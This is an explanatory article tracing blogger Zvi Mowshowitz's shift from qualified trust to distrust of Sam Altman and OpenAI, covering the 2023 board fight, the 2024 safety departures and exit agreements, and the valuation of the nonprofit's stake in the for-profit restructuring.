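# Zvi Mowshowitz's turn against Sam Altman and OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

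## Was Altman sincere? Mowshowitz's qualified trust, May 2023 to March 2024

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that follows artificial intelligence (AI) week by week. Since 2023 he has paid close attention to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and to its chief executive, Sam Altman. In May 2023 he thought Altman's public call for AI regulation was mostly sincere. By the autumn of 2025 he was accusing OpenAI of lobbying in bad faith and of taking a vast sum from the charity that controlled it. His opinion matters to people who follow the subject. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introduced him in the episode *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz* as a leader in making sense of the arguments over AI.

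Mowshowitz believes that advanced AI could kill everyone or take control of the future away from people. He dislikes most regulation and has written that without this danger he would oppose regulating AI too. This context matters for his early praise of Altman, who was asking Congress for AI regulation that Mowshowitz badly wanted.

Most of the later disputes concern OpenAI's unusual legal form. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. It later added a for-profit arm to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of both. Under this "capped profit" arrangement, investors could earn returns up to a limit, and everything above it would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI here means systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's directors did not answer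 to shareholders. They could dismiss the chief executive and choose new directors, but in practice they had little other power.

Mowshowitz numbered posts in two separate series, and their titles are easy to confuse. "AI #12", which contains his May 2023 verdict on Altman, is an issue of his weekly newsletter. "OpenAI #12" is a different post, from nearly two years later, in a series about OpenAI that he began when the company's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. The early posts in that series had titles such as "OpenAI: Facts From a Weekend" and no numbers. He had written five by March 2024 and wrote two more that May. The first numbered post seems to be "OpenAI #8", from June 2024.

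### The Senate hearing

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry. Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for AI models "above a threshold of capabilities", according to the official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether an agency should issue the licences and be able to revoke them, and Altman said yes. He took a different position before the Senate in May 2025. Montgomery did not want a new agency.

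In *AI #12*, Mowshowitz judged Altman favorably. Senator John Kennedy had asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose if they were king or queen for a day. Mowshowitz thought only Altman gave a clear answer, and that it was also the strongest in content, though weaker than he would have liked. He noted that Altman repeatedly said licensing should apply only to sufficiently powerful models, so as not to shut out newcomers or open-source developers. Altman separately warned against squeezing out smaller companies. Angry posts on Twitter were already accusing the witnesses of seeking rules that would protect them from competition. A threshold that exempts small firms is evidence against that charge but doesn't refute it, since any serious challenger to OpenAI would eventually have to cross the threshold.

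Mowshowitz complained that Altman "clearly made a strategic decision" not to say that everyone might die, while hinting at it for those paying attention. Senator Richard Blumenthal had read out an old statement by Altman calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied about jobs, saying that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature" and that he was optimistic about the work of the future. He said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" only after Marcus pointed out that he had not named his worst fear. Mowshowitz's post puts this second reply directly under Blumenthal's question, but the full exchange is, if anything, worse for Altman.

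Even in his most favourable account, Mowshowitz thought Altman would tailor what he said to his audience, but he trusted Altman's motive. He granted that people may reasonably presume that the head of any company says whatever is good for the company. He did not think that was mainly what Altman was doing, and he gave two reasons. The first was that "our fates are rather linked", because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill Altman too. The second was that Altman had no salary and no equity in OpenAI.

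The economist Eli Dourado, who thought Altman was wrong on the merits, also doubted that he was acting selfishly. Robin Hanson, another economist, objected that our stance toward dominant firms that seek regulation should not depend much on how we read a chief executive's sincerity. Mowshowitz agreed that this would be right in an ideal debate, but answered that Altman's sincerity mattered because opponents were already treating his presumed insincerity as evidence against the proposal.

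That answer works as a rebuttal but does little more. If Altman's motives don't count against licensing, they don't support it either, and Mowshowitz's case for licensing never depended on them. But he had adopted a view of Altman's character that he later had to revise.

### No salary and no equity

The premise about money was also less solid than it looked. Altman told Congress that he had no equity in OpenAI, and as a statement about direct holdings nobody in these disputes has shown it to be false. His indirect interests are another matter. In June 2025 the OpenAI Files, a large public compilation of material critical of the company, drew many of them together. Rob Wiblin circulated a summary that the AI model Claude had picked out, and Mowshowitz passed it on to his readers. Its main financial items were these:

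- Altman had held indirect stakes in OpenAI through funds run by Sequoia and Y Combinator.
- He owned 7.5% of Reddit, and his net worth rose by $50 million when Reddit announced a partnership with OpenAI.
- He had invested in the chip company Rain AI, and OpenAI then signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips.
- He personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, and for years did not disclose this to the board.

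Mowshowitz found a few of the compilation's details new, but he did not think they changed the overall picture.

None of this shows that Altman asked for licensing to get rich. His interests in Reddit and Rain AI depended on business deals, which a licensing regime would have done little to help. But Mowshowitz had cited "no equity" as a reason to think Altman had little personal stake in OpenAI's fortunes, and Altman's stake was larger than that phrase suggests.

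In March 2024, in *OpenAI: The Board Expands*, Mowshowitz listed reasons why the board should have expected Altman to fight his dismissal. One was that Altman had no equity: "He loses nothing if the company is destroyed." A chief executive without shares has less reason to lobby for profit, but also less reason to be careful with the company.

### The board fight

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. According to Fortune (2023), the board said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned within hours. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, appeared to have had no warning. About 95% of the staff signed a letter calling on the board to resign, and within five days Altman had a deal to return under a new board.

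In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (2023), published on 22 November, Mowshowitz described the affair as a fight for control that Altman had started. He based this on how the six-person board was divided. Altman and Brockman held two seats. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo wanted a more cautious company, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was the swing vote. In October Toner had co-written an academic paper that rated the safety efforts of Anthropic, a rival, above OpenAI's. Altman reprimanded her, told colleagues that the paper had done damage, and then, on Mowshowitz's account, used the quarrel to try to force her out. With Toner gone, he could have reshaped the rest of the board. In Mowshowitz's view, the directors had to choose between dismissing Altman while Sutskever was willing and letting him take over.

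In the same post, Mowshowitz wrote that Altman sincerely believed his way was best for everyone, and that he understood the dangers of AI better than most. He even said that Altman had "testified frankly before Congress", which is hard to reconcile with the dodge Mowshowitz had described in May.

Altman's allies said instead that effective altruists (members of a philanthropic movement, many of whom worry about AI) had staged a coup against a successful company. One of Mowshowitz's own readers objected that no outsider knew who had moved first, and that the participants might not know either. Another thought his argument relied too heavily on a *New York Times* article, which implied but did not state that Toner's paper had started the conflict. A third asked why the majority had not filled the vacant seats with sympathetic directors.

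OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances, and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Mowshowitz doubted that this had been a real investigation, citing an anonymous interviewee who had told the *Washington Post* that there was no way to share information confidentially. One such source is weak grounds for dismissing the review. He also had less need to dismiss it than he supposed, because WilmerHale found that the board's public statement had accurately recounted its reasons. That finding means the directors were not using the charge that Altman lacked candour as a cover for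 something else, though it does not prove the charge.

Better evidence came in January 2025, when Altman told Bloomberg that he had had problems with "various board members", and that they were unhappy with how he "tried to get them off the board". He denied having been sneaky. In *OpenAI #10*, Mowshowitz thanked him for the candour and treated the remark as an admission of the main point. Because it comes from Altman himself, the remark is strong evidence that he tried to remove directors, but it does not establish that he lied to do it.

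For the lying, the chief source is Keach Hagey's reporting in the *Wall Street Journal* in the spring of 2025. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, drew these claims from it, among others:

- Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board. McCauley had said no such thing.
- Altman told the board that a joint safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner found that it had approved one.
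- Altman told Murati that the legal department had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip the panel's review. The head lawyer denied it.

Mowshowitz thought the first of these was enough by itself to justify firing Altman. He argued that a board should fire a CEO who lies to directors about other directors to gain control of the board, more or less regardless of anything else. In his view, either the directors had a duty to dismiss Altman or they were lying about what had happened.

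Sutskever's deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came in November 2025. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible while most of the board was friendly to Altman.

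Mowshowitz said in "OpenAI #12" that Hagey's reporting had confirmed his story. In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* he added that the dismissal was "mostly not a fight over AI safety", and that he had said so at the time. He was partly right. The central claim of his 2023 account, that Altman tried to remove Toner from the board, has held up well. But that account also put considerable weight on a clash over OpenAI's direction, with cautious directors on one side, and by 2025 his emphasis had moved to dishonesty and bad management. His claim that "Altman started it" has held up less well. If Sutskever had wanted Altman out for a year, the move against Toner was a trigger, and perhaps not the beginning.

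The evidence is also not fully independent, because many of the examples in Hagey's account rest on screenshots from Murati's messages. When a lawyer asked Sutskever who had told him that Altman set Murati against Daniela Amodei, a former colleague, he named Murati. Murati herself had said in March 2024 that she had never approached the board about Altman, had only answered directors' questions, and had fought their decision. Her later testimony partly resolves this problem. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, she said on video that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth.

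Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who had recently criticised the company's legal tactics, also defended Altman, writing that history would find him "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Mowshowitz called that clearly inaccurate, but still thought Altman "above replacement", meaning better than the executive OpenAI would probably get instead. One of Mowshowitz's readers thought the affair now looked like an ordinary break-up between cofounders, unusual mainly because the dismissed one came back.

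### "I too like Sam Altman"

Mowshowitz already both liked and distrusted Altman in March 2024, when he wrote "The Board Expands". In it he responded to Jeffrey Ladish, who had written that he rather liked Altman but considered him deeply untrustworthy, a man who says one thing to your face and another behind your back. "I too like Sam Altman," Mowshowitz wrote. He praised Altman's writing, his medical and fusion ventures and his serious engagement with the dangers of AI, and most of all that Altman "strives for what he believes is good". But he also wrote that Altman's greatest skills were political manoeuvring and deception, and that "by all reports, you cannot trust what this man tells you". He still preferred Altman to the heads of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral.

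These two judgements are in tension. Much of the evidence for Altman's good intentions was what he had said and written, which is weaker evidence if his word is unreliable. The medical and fusion ventures are better evidence because they are things he did, but we can infer little from them about how he would run OpenAI.

Two months later, just after Mowshowitz published a severe post on the contracts that OpenAI made departing employees sign, a reader quoted the praise from March and asked for a retrospective on what had gone wrong with his evaluation. Another reader pasted in the lines about distrust that came right after the praise. The first conceded the point but replied that Mowshowitz's earlier posts had been even more positive, and that this was just a recent example.

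The quotation was misleading about the March passage, but the longer record gives the first reader some support. "AI #12" observes that Altman had avoided an awkward truth but doesn't warn that his word is unreliable, and Mowshowitz praises Altman's frankness in the November 2023 post. Most of what Mowshowitz learned in between was about how Altman treated colleagues and directors, and little of that was public before the board fight.

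Other readers thought Mowshowitz had begun to err in the opposite direction. Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that March that he had at times feared the board fight would be among the worst things ever to happen for AI safety. Mowshowitz asked why, in that case, Altman had not backed a handover to Murati and a search for an outside successor. He called the remark "a confession" that Altman had been willing to put AI safety at risk "to keep power".

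One reader found this style of argument "kind of horrifying". Another suggested other explanations for Altman's behavior. He might have believed that a change of chief executive would cost OpenAI its momentum, which he thought was good for safety. He might have doubted that anyone suitable could replace him. He might have acted out of hurt at a public humiliation, or feared the worst only for brief moments and otherwise expected to win. This reader thought it was a bit reckless to infer someone's priorities from a single remark about a complicated struggle.

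The objection is sound. Mowshowitz's inference holds only if Altman shared his belief that a handover would have been fine for safety, and nothing in the remark shows that he did. The reader who raised the objection also criticized Altman's performance, complaining that he had talked at length about the old board's inexperience without ever allowing that its members might have been both inexperienced and right about him.

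## Did OpenAI mislead its staff and the public? The departures and exit agreements of 2024

In March 2024 Mowshowitz still thought that Altman was trying to do what he believed was good. Within a few days of each other that May, the two leaders of OpenAI's best-known safety team resigned and a reporter revealed why former employees so rarely criticised the company. By the end of the month Mowshowitz had stopped giving OpenAI's statements the benefit of the doubt.

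OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, led it with Jan Leike. Both left in mid-May 2024, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and the company then dissolved the team. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was on the team during a two-year leave at OpenAI, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that Leike's resignation shocked him and others.

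### Who left, and why

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* listed seven safety researchers who had left within about six months: Sutskever, Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov, William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Lowe. He compared this with the size of the Superalignment team, which was about 20 people according to an interview with Leike.

Seven out of 20 overstates the share that left, because the list covers safety researchers in general and the 20 covers one team. OpenAI fired two of the seven, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, in April for allegedly leaking confidential information, though Mowshowitz thought the breach looked technical and harmless. Turnover was also high in calmer times. According to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a 2022 post by an OpenAI employee, three of the seven people on the main alignment team at the end of 2020 had left within two years. Still, losing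 seven safety researchers in six months, including both leaders of the flagship team, is a lot.

Mowshowitz also asked three chatbots to name the ten people who had mattered most to OpenAI's work on the safety of future AI. More than 70% of those named had left, which he called "enemy action". This is much weaker evidence, because the lists reach back years and some of the people on them are well known partly for what they did after leaving.

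Leike said publicly that he left because he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled to get computing power. Over the past years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and societal impact as well as the control of superhuman AI. He did not mention Altman or accuse anyone of lying.

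Altman answered that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer statement, he and Greg Brockman pointed to the company's safety work on GPT-4 and to its Preparedness Framework, a policy for assessing dangerous capabilities. They added that OpenAI was willing to delay releases if a model did not meet its safety bar. Mowshowitz found nothing new in the statement, and nothing that addressed Leike's complaints about resources.

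Some observers gave the departures less weight than Mowshowitz did. The writer Colin Fraser argued that OpenAI could not afford basic research into what he considered science-fiction scenarios. Mowshowitz replied that a company so good at raising money was not short of resources, and that a clash of cultures fitted the facts better. Another commenter thought Superalignment's technical approach was bad and was happy to see the resources go elsewhere. Mowshowitz doubted that the approach would work for the most advanced systems, but he expected it to be useful for the next generation or so. He also granted that the exits of Sutskever and Leike, taken alone, might be personal fallout from the board fight, but he based his case on the wider pattern.

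### The promise of computing power

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. ("Compute" is the processing power needed to train and run AI models.) A member of the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI often refused requests for a fraction of that amount. *Fortune* later reported that OpenAI never delivered the promised 20%.

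Zack Stein-Perlman, who tracks the commitments of AI companies, had pointed out that the promise was smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of whatever it would own later. If, hypothetically, OpenAI's total compute grew tenfold by 2027, the promised share would be 2% of the total. The promise also ran over four years, so OpenAI could in principle have held most of the compute back until the end.

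This objection helps defend OpenAI on the letter of the promise, which still had more than three years to run in May 2024, but does little to defend it on the substance. If the promise was so easy to keep, it is harder to see why the company kept refusing requests, and after it dissolved the team, nobody was left to receive the rest. When US senators asked about the commitment in 2024, OpenAI described it as a commitment to AI safety. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that everyone he knew of, including people at OpenAI, had understood it to be for Superalignment. He added that many people mistakenly thought OpenAI had promised 20% of all its compute, and that the company had not corrected them.

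Mowshowitz dismissed the four-year defence as "Obvious Nonsense" and called the promise a lie. He argued that OpenAI either could have kept it or knew from the start that it could not. But OpenAI may instead have meant what it said in July 2023 and then found more profitable uses for its chips. That would be a serious breach, since researchers may have joined or stayed because of the promise, but the promise would not have been a lie when OpenAI made it. In April 2026, in *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz called the promise "valuable and load bearing and then massively broken", and wrote in the heading that Superalignment had always been fake. There is good evidence that the promise was broken, but later refusals provide little evidence of what Altman intended in 2023, which is what the claim that it was always fake depends on.

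### How the exit agreement worked

Vox reporter Kelsey Piper broke the story of OpenAI's exit agreements on 17 May 2024 and published the underlying documents the following week. Nearly everything Mowshowitz wrote about the agreements depends on her work. She described a process that began on an employee's first day.

1. New employees received much of their pay as "profit participation units", a form of equity in OpenAI. For many people these were worth more than their salary. The joining paperwork said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days, or OpenAI would cancel their units. This applied to vested equity, meaning units they had already earned. Lawyers normally use "general release" for a waiver of legal claims, so even a careful reader would have expected to promise no more than not to sue.
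2. On leaving, the employee found that the release was a long contract with much else in it. It included a nondisparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, even on the basis of public information. Piper's example was that telling a friend OpenAI's latest research paper was poor might break it. A secrecy clause covered the agreement itself, so people who signed could not explain why they had gone quiet.
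3. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, although the original contract allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week to consult a lawyer, a representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another employee, who wanted two more weeks, heard that not signing "could impact your equity". OpenAI did give more time to people who held out.
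4. One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. According to Piper's second story, which *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* excerpts, OpenAI then stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and said that it could prevent him from selling it.

The last step matters because OpenAI is a private company. Its staff could sell their units only at tender offers, which are sale events that the company runs. Its documents gave it full discretion over who could take part. An employee shut out of every tender offer would still own the units but could not sell them.

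Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, risking equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth. A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody who had refused before him.

### What Altman knew

Altman replied on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it, said this was "on me", and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said the team had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and invited worried former employees to contact him.

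The statement that OpenAI never took back equity may well be true, but it doesn't address Mowshowitz's complaint, which was that the threat kept former employees silent, not that they lost money. If nearly everyone signs because of a threat, the company never has to carry it out.

The claim of ignorance is harder to judge, because the documents have different signatures on them:

| Document | Who signed it | What the signature bears on |
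|---|---|---|
| Incorporation papers of the company that handles staff equity, April 2023 | Altman | The power to cancel vested equity when someone does not sign a release, and to decide who may sell |
| Termination letters stating the 60-day condition | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | The threat as departing staff received it |
| The exit agreement with its secrecy and nondisparagement clauses | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | The terms that silenced people |

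Gizmodo wrote that these papers complicated the executives' claims not to have known. They complicate some of those claims more than others. Kwon and Lightcap signed the documents that went to departing employees, and it is very hard to believe that neither knew what the documents were for. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February, but Mowshowitz noted that Lightcap's name was on a document dated as late as 29 April 2024. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that it was his fault the company had taken so long to catch it.

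Altman's signature proves that he formally approved the power to cancel vested equity, but not that he read the clause. It is not evidence of what the "general release" contained or of the seven-day deadlines, which appear in papers that other people signed. The documents are stronger evidence against his statement if "this was happening" referred to the provision than if it referred to the way his staff used it. Vox asked OpenAI whether his signature contradicted his statement and got no answer.

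Mowshowitz did not believe Altman. He conceded that a chief executive cannot read every contract and that many lawyers make contracts as one-sided as they can. But after asking around, he concluded that lawyers do not add terms this extreme without being asked. A California employment lawyer told Piper that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual", which supports his view that such terms were rare. Others defended Altman by arguing that he was too clever to set himself up for a scandal like this, but Mowshowitz said he had learned to give arguments of that kind very little weight.

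In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a declaration to the court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements and how involved he was (Goldman 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a rival, but he also held OpenAI equity that would lose value if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation. The evidence as a whole makes it more likely than not that Altman at least knew OpenAI could threaten people's equity, but it does not prove that he lied.

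### What silence was worth

Mowshowitz argued that from May 2024 outsiders could no longer treat the silence of former staff as evidence that nothing was badly wrong at OpenAI, because former staff would have kept quiet either way.

An example with invented probabilities illustrates how much the exit agreement changes what can be inferred from former employees' silence. It starts with even odds that OpenAI has serious problems, then compares how likely silence is with and without the agreement.

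| | Chance of silence if there are serious problems | Chance of silence if there are none | Likelihood ratio | Chance of serious problems, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former staff free to speak | 30% | 90% | 3 | 25% |
| Former staff bound by the agreement | 95% | 98% | 1.03 | 49% |

The likelihood ratio is the third column divided by the second, and it measures how strongly silence supports the view that all is well. When people are free to speak, silence is three times as likely at a healthy company as at a troubled one, so the chance of serious problems falls from 50% to 25%. When the agreement binds them, the ratio is close to 1 and the chance barely changes. Someone who had found the silence reassuring should therefore return to roughly their original estimate, but the argument gives them no reason to go above it.

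Mowshowitz went further and asked what OpenAI was so keen to hide. This separate inference rests on the existence of the clauses, not on former employees' silence, and it works only if troubled companies are more likely than healthy ones to impose such terms. They probably are, but perhaps not by much, since a company with ordinary secrets that is sensitive to criticism would also want to control its critics. Piper found one other large company, TikTok, that did something similar.

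He also conceded that departing staff would presumably have broken their contracts if they had thought a particular project was about to destroy humanity, unless they thought speaking out would do no good. Their silence was therefore still evidence against an imminent catastrophe, but it could no longer rule out his main worry, that OpenAI would handle AGI irresponsibly at some unknown point in the future.

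The argument was partly tested in late May, when OpenAI began to release former employees from the clauses and criticism followed. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had resigned on 14 May, said publicly that OpenAI's failures to take responsibility went well beyond Superalignment. Within weeks, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounted, a group of whistleblowers accused the company of putting profits and growth first, and Kokotajlo said it was "recklessly racing" to build AGI. So former employees did have criticisms that the clauses could have suppressed, mostly about priorities and culture, like Leike's.

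Mowshowitz suggested that without this leverage the board's dismissal of Altman might have lasted, because former employees could have backed up the directors. This is doubtful, because the people who did most to bring Altman back were current employees, who had not signed exit agreements.

In his second post that May, he wrote that he would be "reacting to OpenAI accordingly" from then on, and ended with "Prove me wrong, kids." He advised people not to take jobs at OpenAI, even to work on safety, and thought the new board could reasonably fire Altman again.

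### The replies

OpenAI's best answer was to change its practice. It wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, and that it would not enforce the nondisparagement clauses. It also dropped the clause from its standard paperwork and said it was "incredibly sorry" to be doing so only now. It did not release people whose nondisparagement agreements bound both sides. One LessWrong reader suspected that OpenAI had written to only some people to get a good headline, but several former employees publicly confirmed that they had received the letter.

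Mowshowitz called this a large positive step, but he doubted that the letter was legally binding and noted that it did not mention tender offers. OpenAI had told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". He pointed out that this did not promise them the same price regardless of what they had signed or said. His complaint about tender offers was fair, because OpenAI had used them to threaten someone who refused to sign.

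A lawyer who drafts employment agreements told Mowshowitz that most of this was standard practice. People who receive equity should expect a nondisparagement clause, the lawyer said, and anyone who signs a broad release without legal advice has only themselves to blame. But the lawyer objected to the seven-day deadline, calling it highly unusual and not acceptable, and did not think it fair for a "release of claims" to require lifelong silence. Nondisparagement clauses are common in initial job offers, but OpenAI put its clause in a document with a misleading name and presented it when people left, with pay they had already earned at stake.

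The charge that OpenAI misled the public about its aims is less well supported. Mowshowitz relayed a post by Ozzie Gooen, *What's going on with OpenAI's messaging*, which said that the company tailored its message to each audience, telling recruits that it would probably build transformative AI, regulators that it was making nothing dangerous, and investors that safety would cost little. A commenter objected that this would be damning if true, but that Gooen had given no concrete examples. Gooen agreed that examples would have made the post stronger. His versions of OpenAI's claims are also paraphrases, and not all of them conflict, since a company can expect to build transformative AI and honestly believe that it will be safe.

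Mowshowitz had a more concrete example in Sky, a ChatGPT voice that many listeners thought sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson. Altman had twice asked Johansson to lend her voice to ChatGPT, and had tweeted the word "her", the title of a film in which she voices an AI. OpenAI called the resemblance a coincidence but withdrew the voice. After further reporting, Mowshowitz accepted that the company had probably not told Sky's actress to imitate anyone. He still found the claim of coincidence implausible, because OpenAI could have picked a close match from the 400 candidates who answered its casting call. That is possible but unproven, and the case is much weaker than the one over the contracts.

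Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI in mid-2025 after just over a year, later questioned Mowshowitz's picture of the company. OpenAI had grown so fast that French-Owen was already among the longest-serving 30% of its staff (Willison, 2025). In his essay *Reflections on OpenAI*, he wrote that safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading Mowshowitz or LessWrong. He said many people worked on it, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons. Fewer worked on what he called theoretical risks, such as AI systems that seek power, and he said much of the safety work went unpublished.

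Mowshowitz quoted this in *AI #125* and was glad to hear it, but said he could not judge unpublished work and that "their safety focus is not my safety focus". Both men can be right, because French-Owen's account is good evidence that OpenAI had not given up on safety altogether, but is largely consistent with Mowshowitz's view on the longer-term risks. French-Owen could not say whether things had become worse, because he arrived at about the time OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team.

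The same newsletter shows that "accordingly" still allowed Mowshowitz to believe some of OpenAI's claims. OpenAI had just delayed a model that anyone would be able to download, saying it needed more safety tests. Mowshowitz called this "excellent and responsible behavior" and believed the stated reason because OpenAI had little to gain by inventing it. He now considered the company's incentives when deciding how much to trust what it said.

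Some insiders grew more distrustful of OpenAI. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a 2022 post by an employee, argued that the company's leaders cared about the risk of human extinction and that its alignment work was much more than a token effort. Altman and Mira Murati had reviewed a draft. In March 2026 the author added a note saying that many of the post's claims no longer held true, and that OpenAI and its leadership had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements". The author referred readers to a May 2024 retrospective on whether the claims were accurate in 2022, and still roughly endorsed it, but had since come to a somewhat more negative view. The words "no longer" imply that OpenAI changed, but the note does not settle whether the post was already too generous in 2022.

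According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The three safety researchers said the company had put its corporate interests before safety, which OpenAI denied. Korbak said he was told he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in.

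## What was the nonprofit owed? The for-profit restructuring, 2024 to 2025

In September 2024, four months after the exit agreements came to light, OpenAI was preparing to take its business out of the nonprofit's control. According to Axios' *What's behind OpenAI's potential governance shift* (2024), the board was weighing the change while the company tried to raise about $6.5 billion at a $150 billion valuation. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The change would also remove the caps on investors' returns, and Altman might receive equity for the first time. A spokesperson said the nonprofit was "core to our mission" and would continue to exist.

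OpenAI said it had to restructure because it could not raise enough capital in its existing form, and investors in that autumn's funding round gave it two years to do so. But American law does not let a charity give away valuable assets to private investors. If the nonprofit gave up its control and its claim on future profits, it had to get a fair price for them.

### What the nonprofit had to sell

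Mowshowitz tried to work out that price in October 2024, in a post called "The Mask Comes Off: At What Price?". His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and buyers pay extra for control.
2. It also owned whatever profit remained once investors had reached their caps.
3. Most of OpenAI's expected value came from futures in which it builds AGI and earns enormous sums. In those futures, profits would go far beyond the caps.
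4. So the nonprofit already held most of OpenAI's expected value, and should not accept a minority stake in exchange.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* later summarised Mowshowitz's conclusion that a sale at fair market value would leave the nonprofit with over 50% of the shares. In 2024 the nonprofit was reportedly offered at least 25%. At a valuation of $150 billion, a 25% share was worth $37.5 billion, the figure that Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* discussed.

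Control is the harder of the two assets to value. Buyers typically pay a premium of 20–30% for control of a company, and sometimes as much as 70%, according to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*. Those buyers want control to make money, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit held it to protect the public. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the nonprofit could make sure the work was safe only from its position inside the company. "It's not a numerical amount," she said. If she is right, no number of shares could have fairly paid for control, and Mowshowitz's 50% would at best pay for the profits.

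OpenAI did have a formula for dividing its profits. Matt Levine described Microsoft's part of it in *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024), an issue of his Bloomberg column Money Stuff. Earlier investors took the first $194 million, and Microsoft got 75% of the next $17.3 billion. After that, until Microsoft reached its cap, it got 49%, employees 41%, other investors 8% and the nonprofit 2%.

Levine wrote that he had no idea what the cap was. For illustration, he supposed that Microsoft could earn ten times its investment, in which case it would hit its cap once OpenAI's total profits reached about $272 billion. Mowshowitz later cited this illustrative figure as Levine's estimate.

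The nonprofit's claim on OpenAI's profits was like an option to buy shares at a very high price, worth very little in most possible futures and a fortune in a few. Levine's figures can make the 2024 offer look generous when applied to a single outcome. If OpenAI's lifetime profits came to exactly $157 billion, its valuation after the funding round, the nonprofit would collect 2% of the last $139.5 billion, or less than $3 billion, while a 25% stake would bring it about $39 billion. But a valuation is an average over many possible futures, and this example leaves out the few in which the claim was most valuable. Mowshowitz's argument therefore depends mainly on how likely OpenAI is to succeed on an extreme scale.

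### The cap against a fixed stake

A simplified calculation makes this dependence clearer. Suppose investors' capped claims total C and the company eventually returns V to all its owners. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets V − C if V is larger than C, and nothing otherwise. With a fixed 26% stake, which is what it received in the end, it gets 0.26V. The cap is worth more when

V − C > 0.26V, which means V > C/0.74.

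If C is $1 trillion, the two arrangements are equal at about $1.35 trillion. All the figures here are illustrative.

| Total returned (V) | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
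| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

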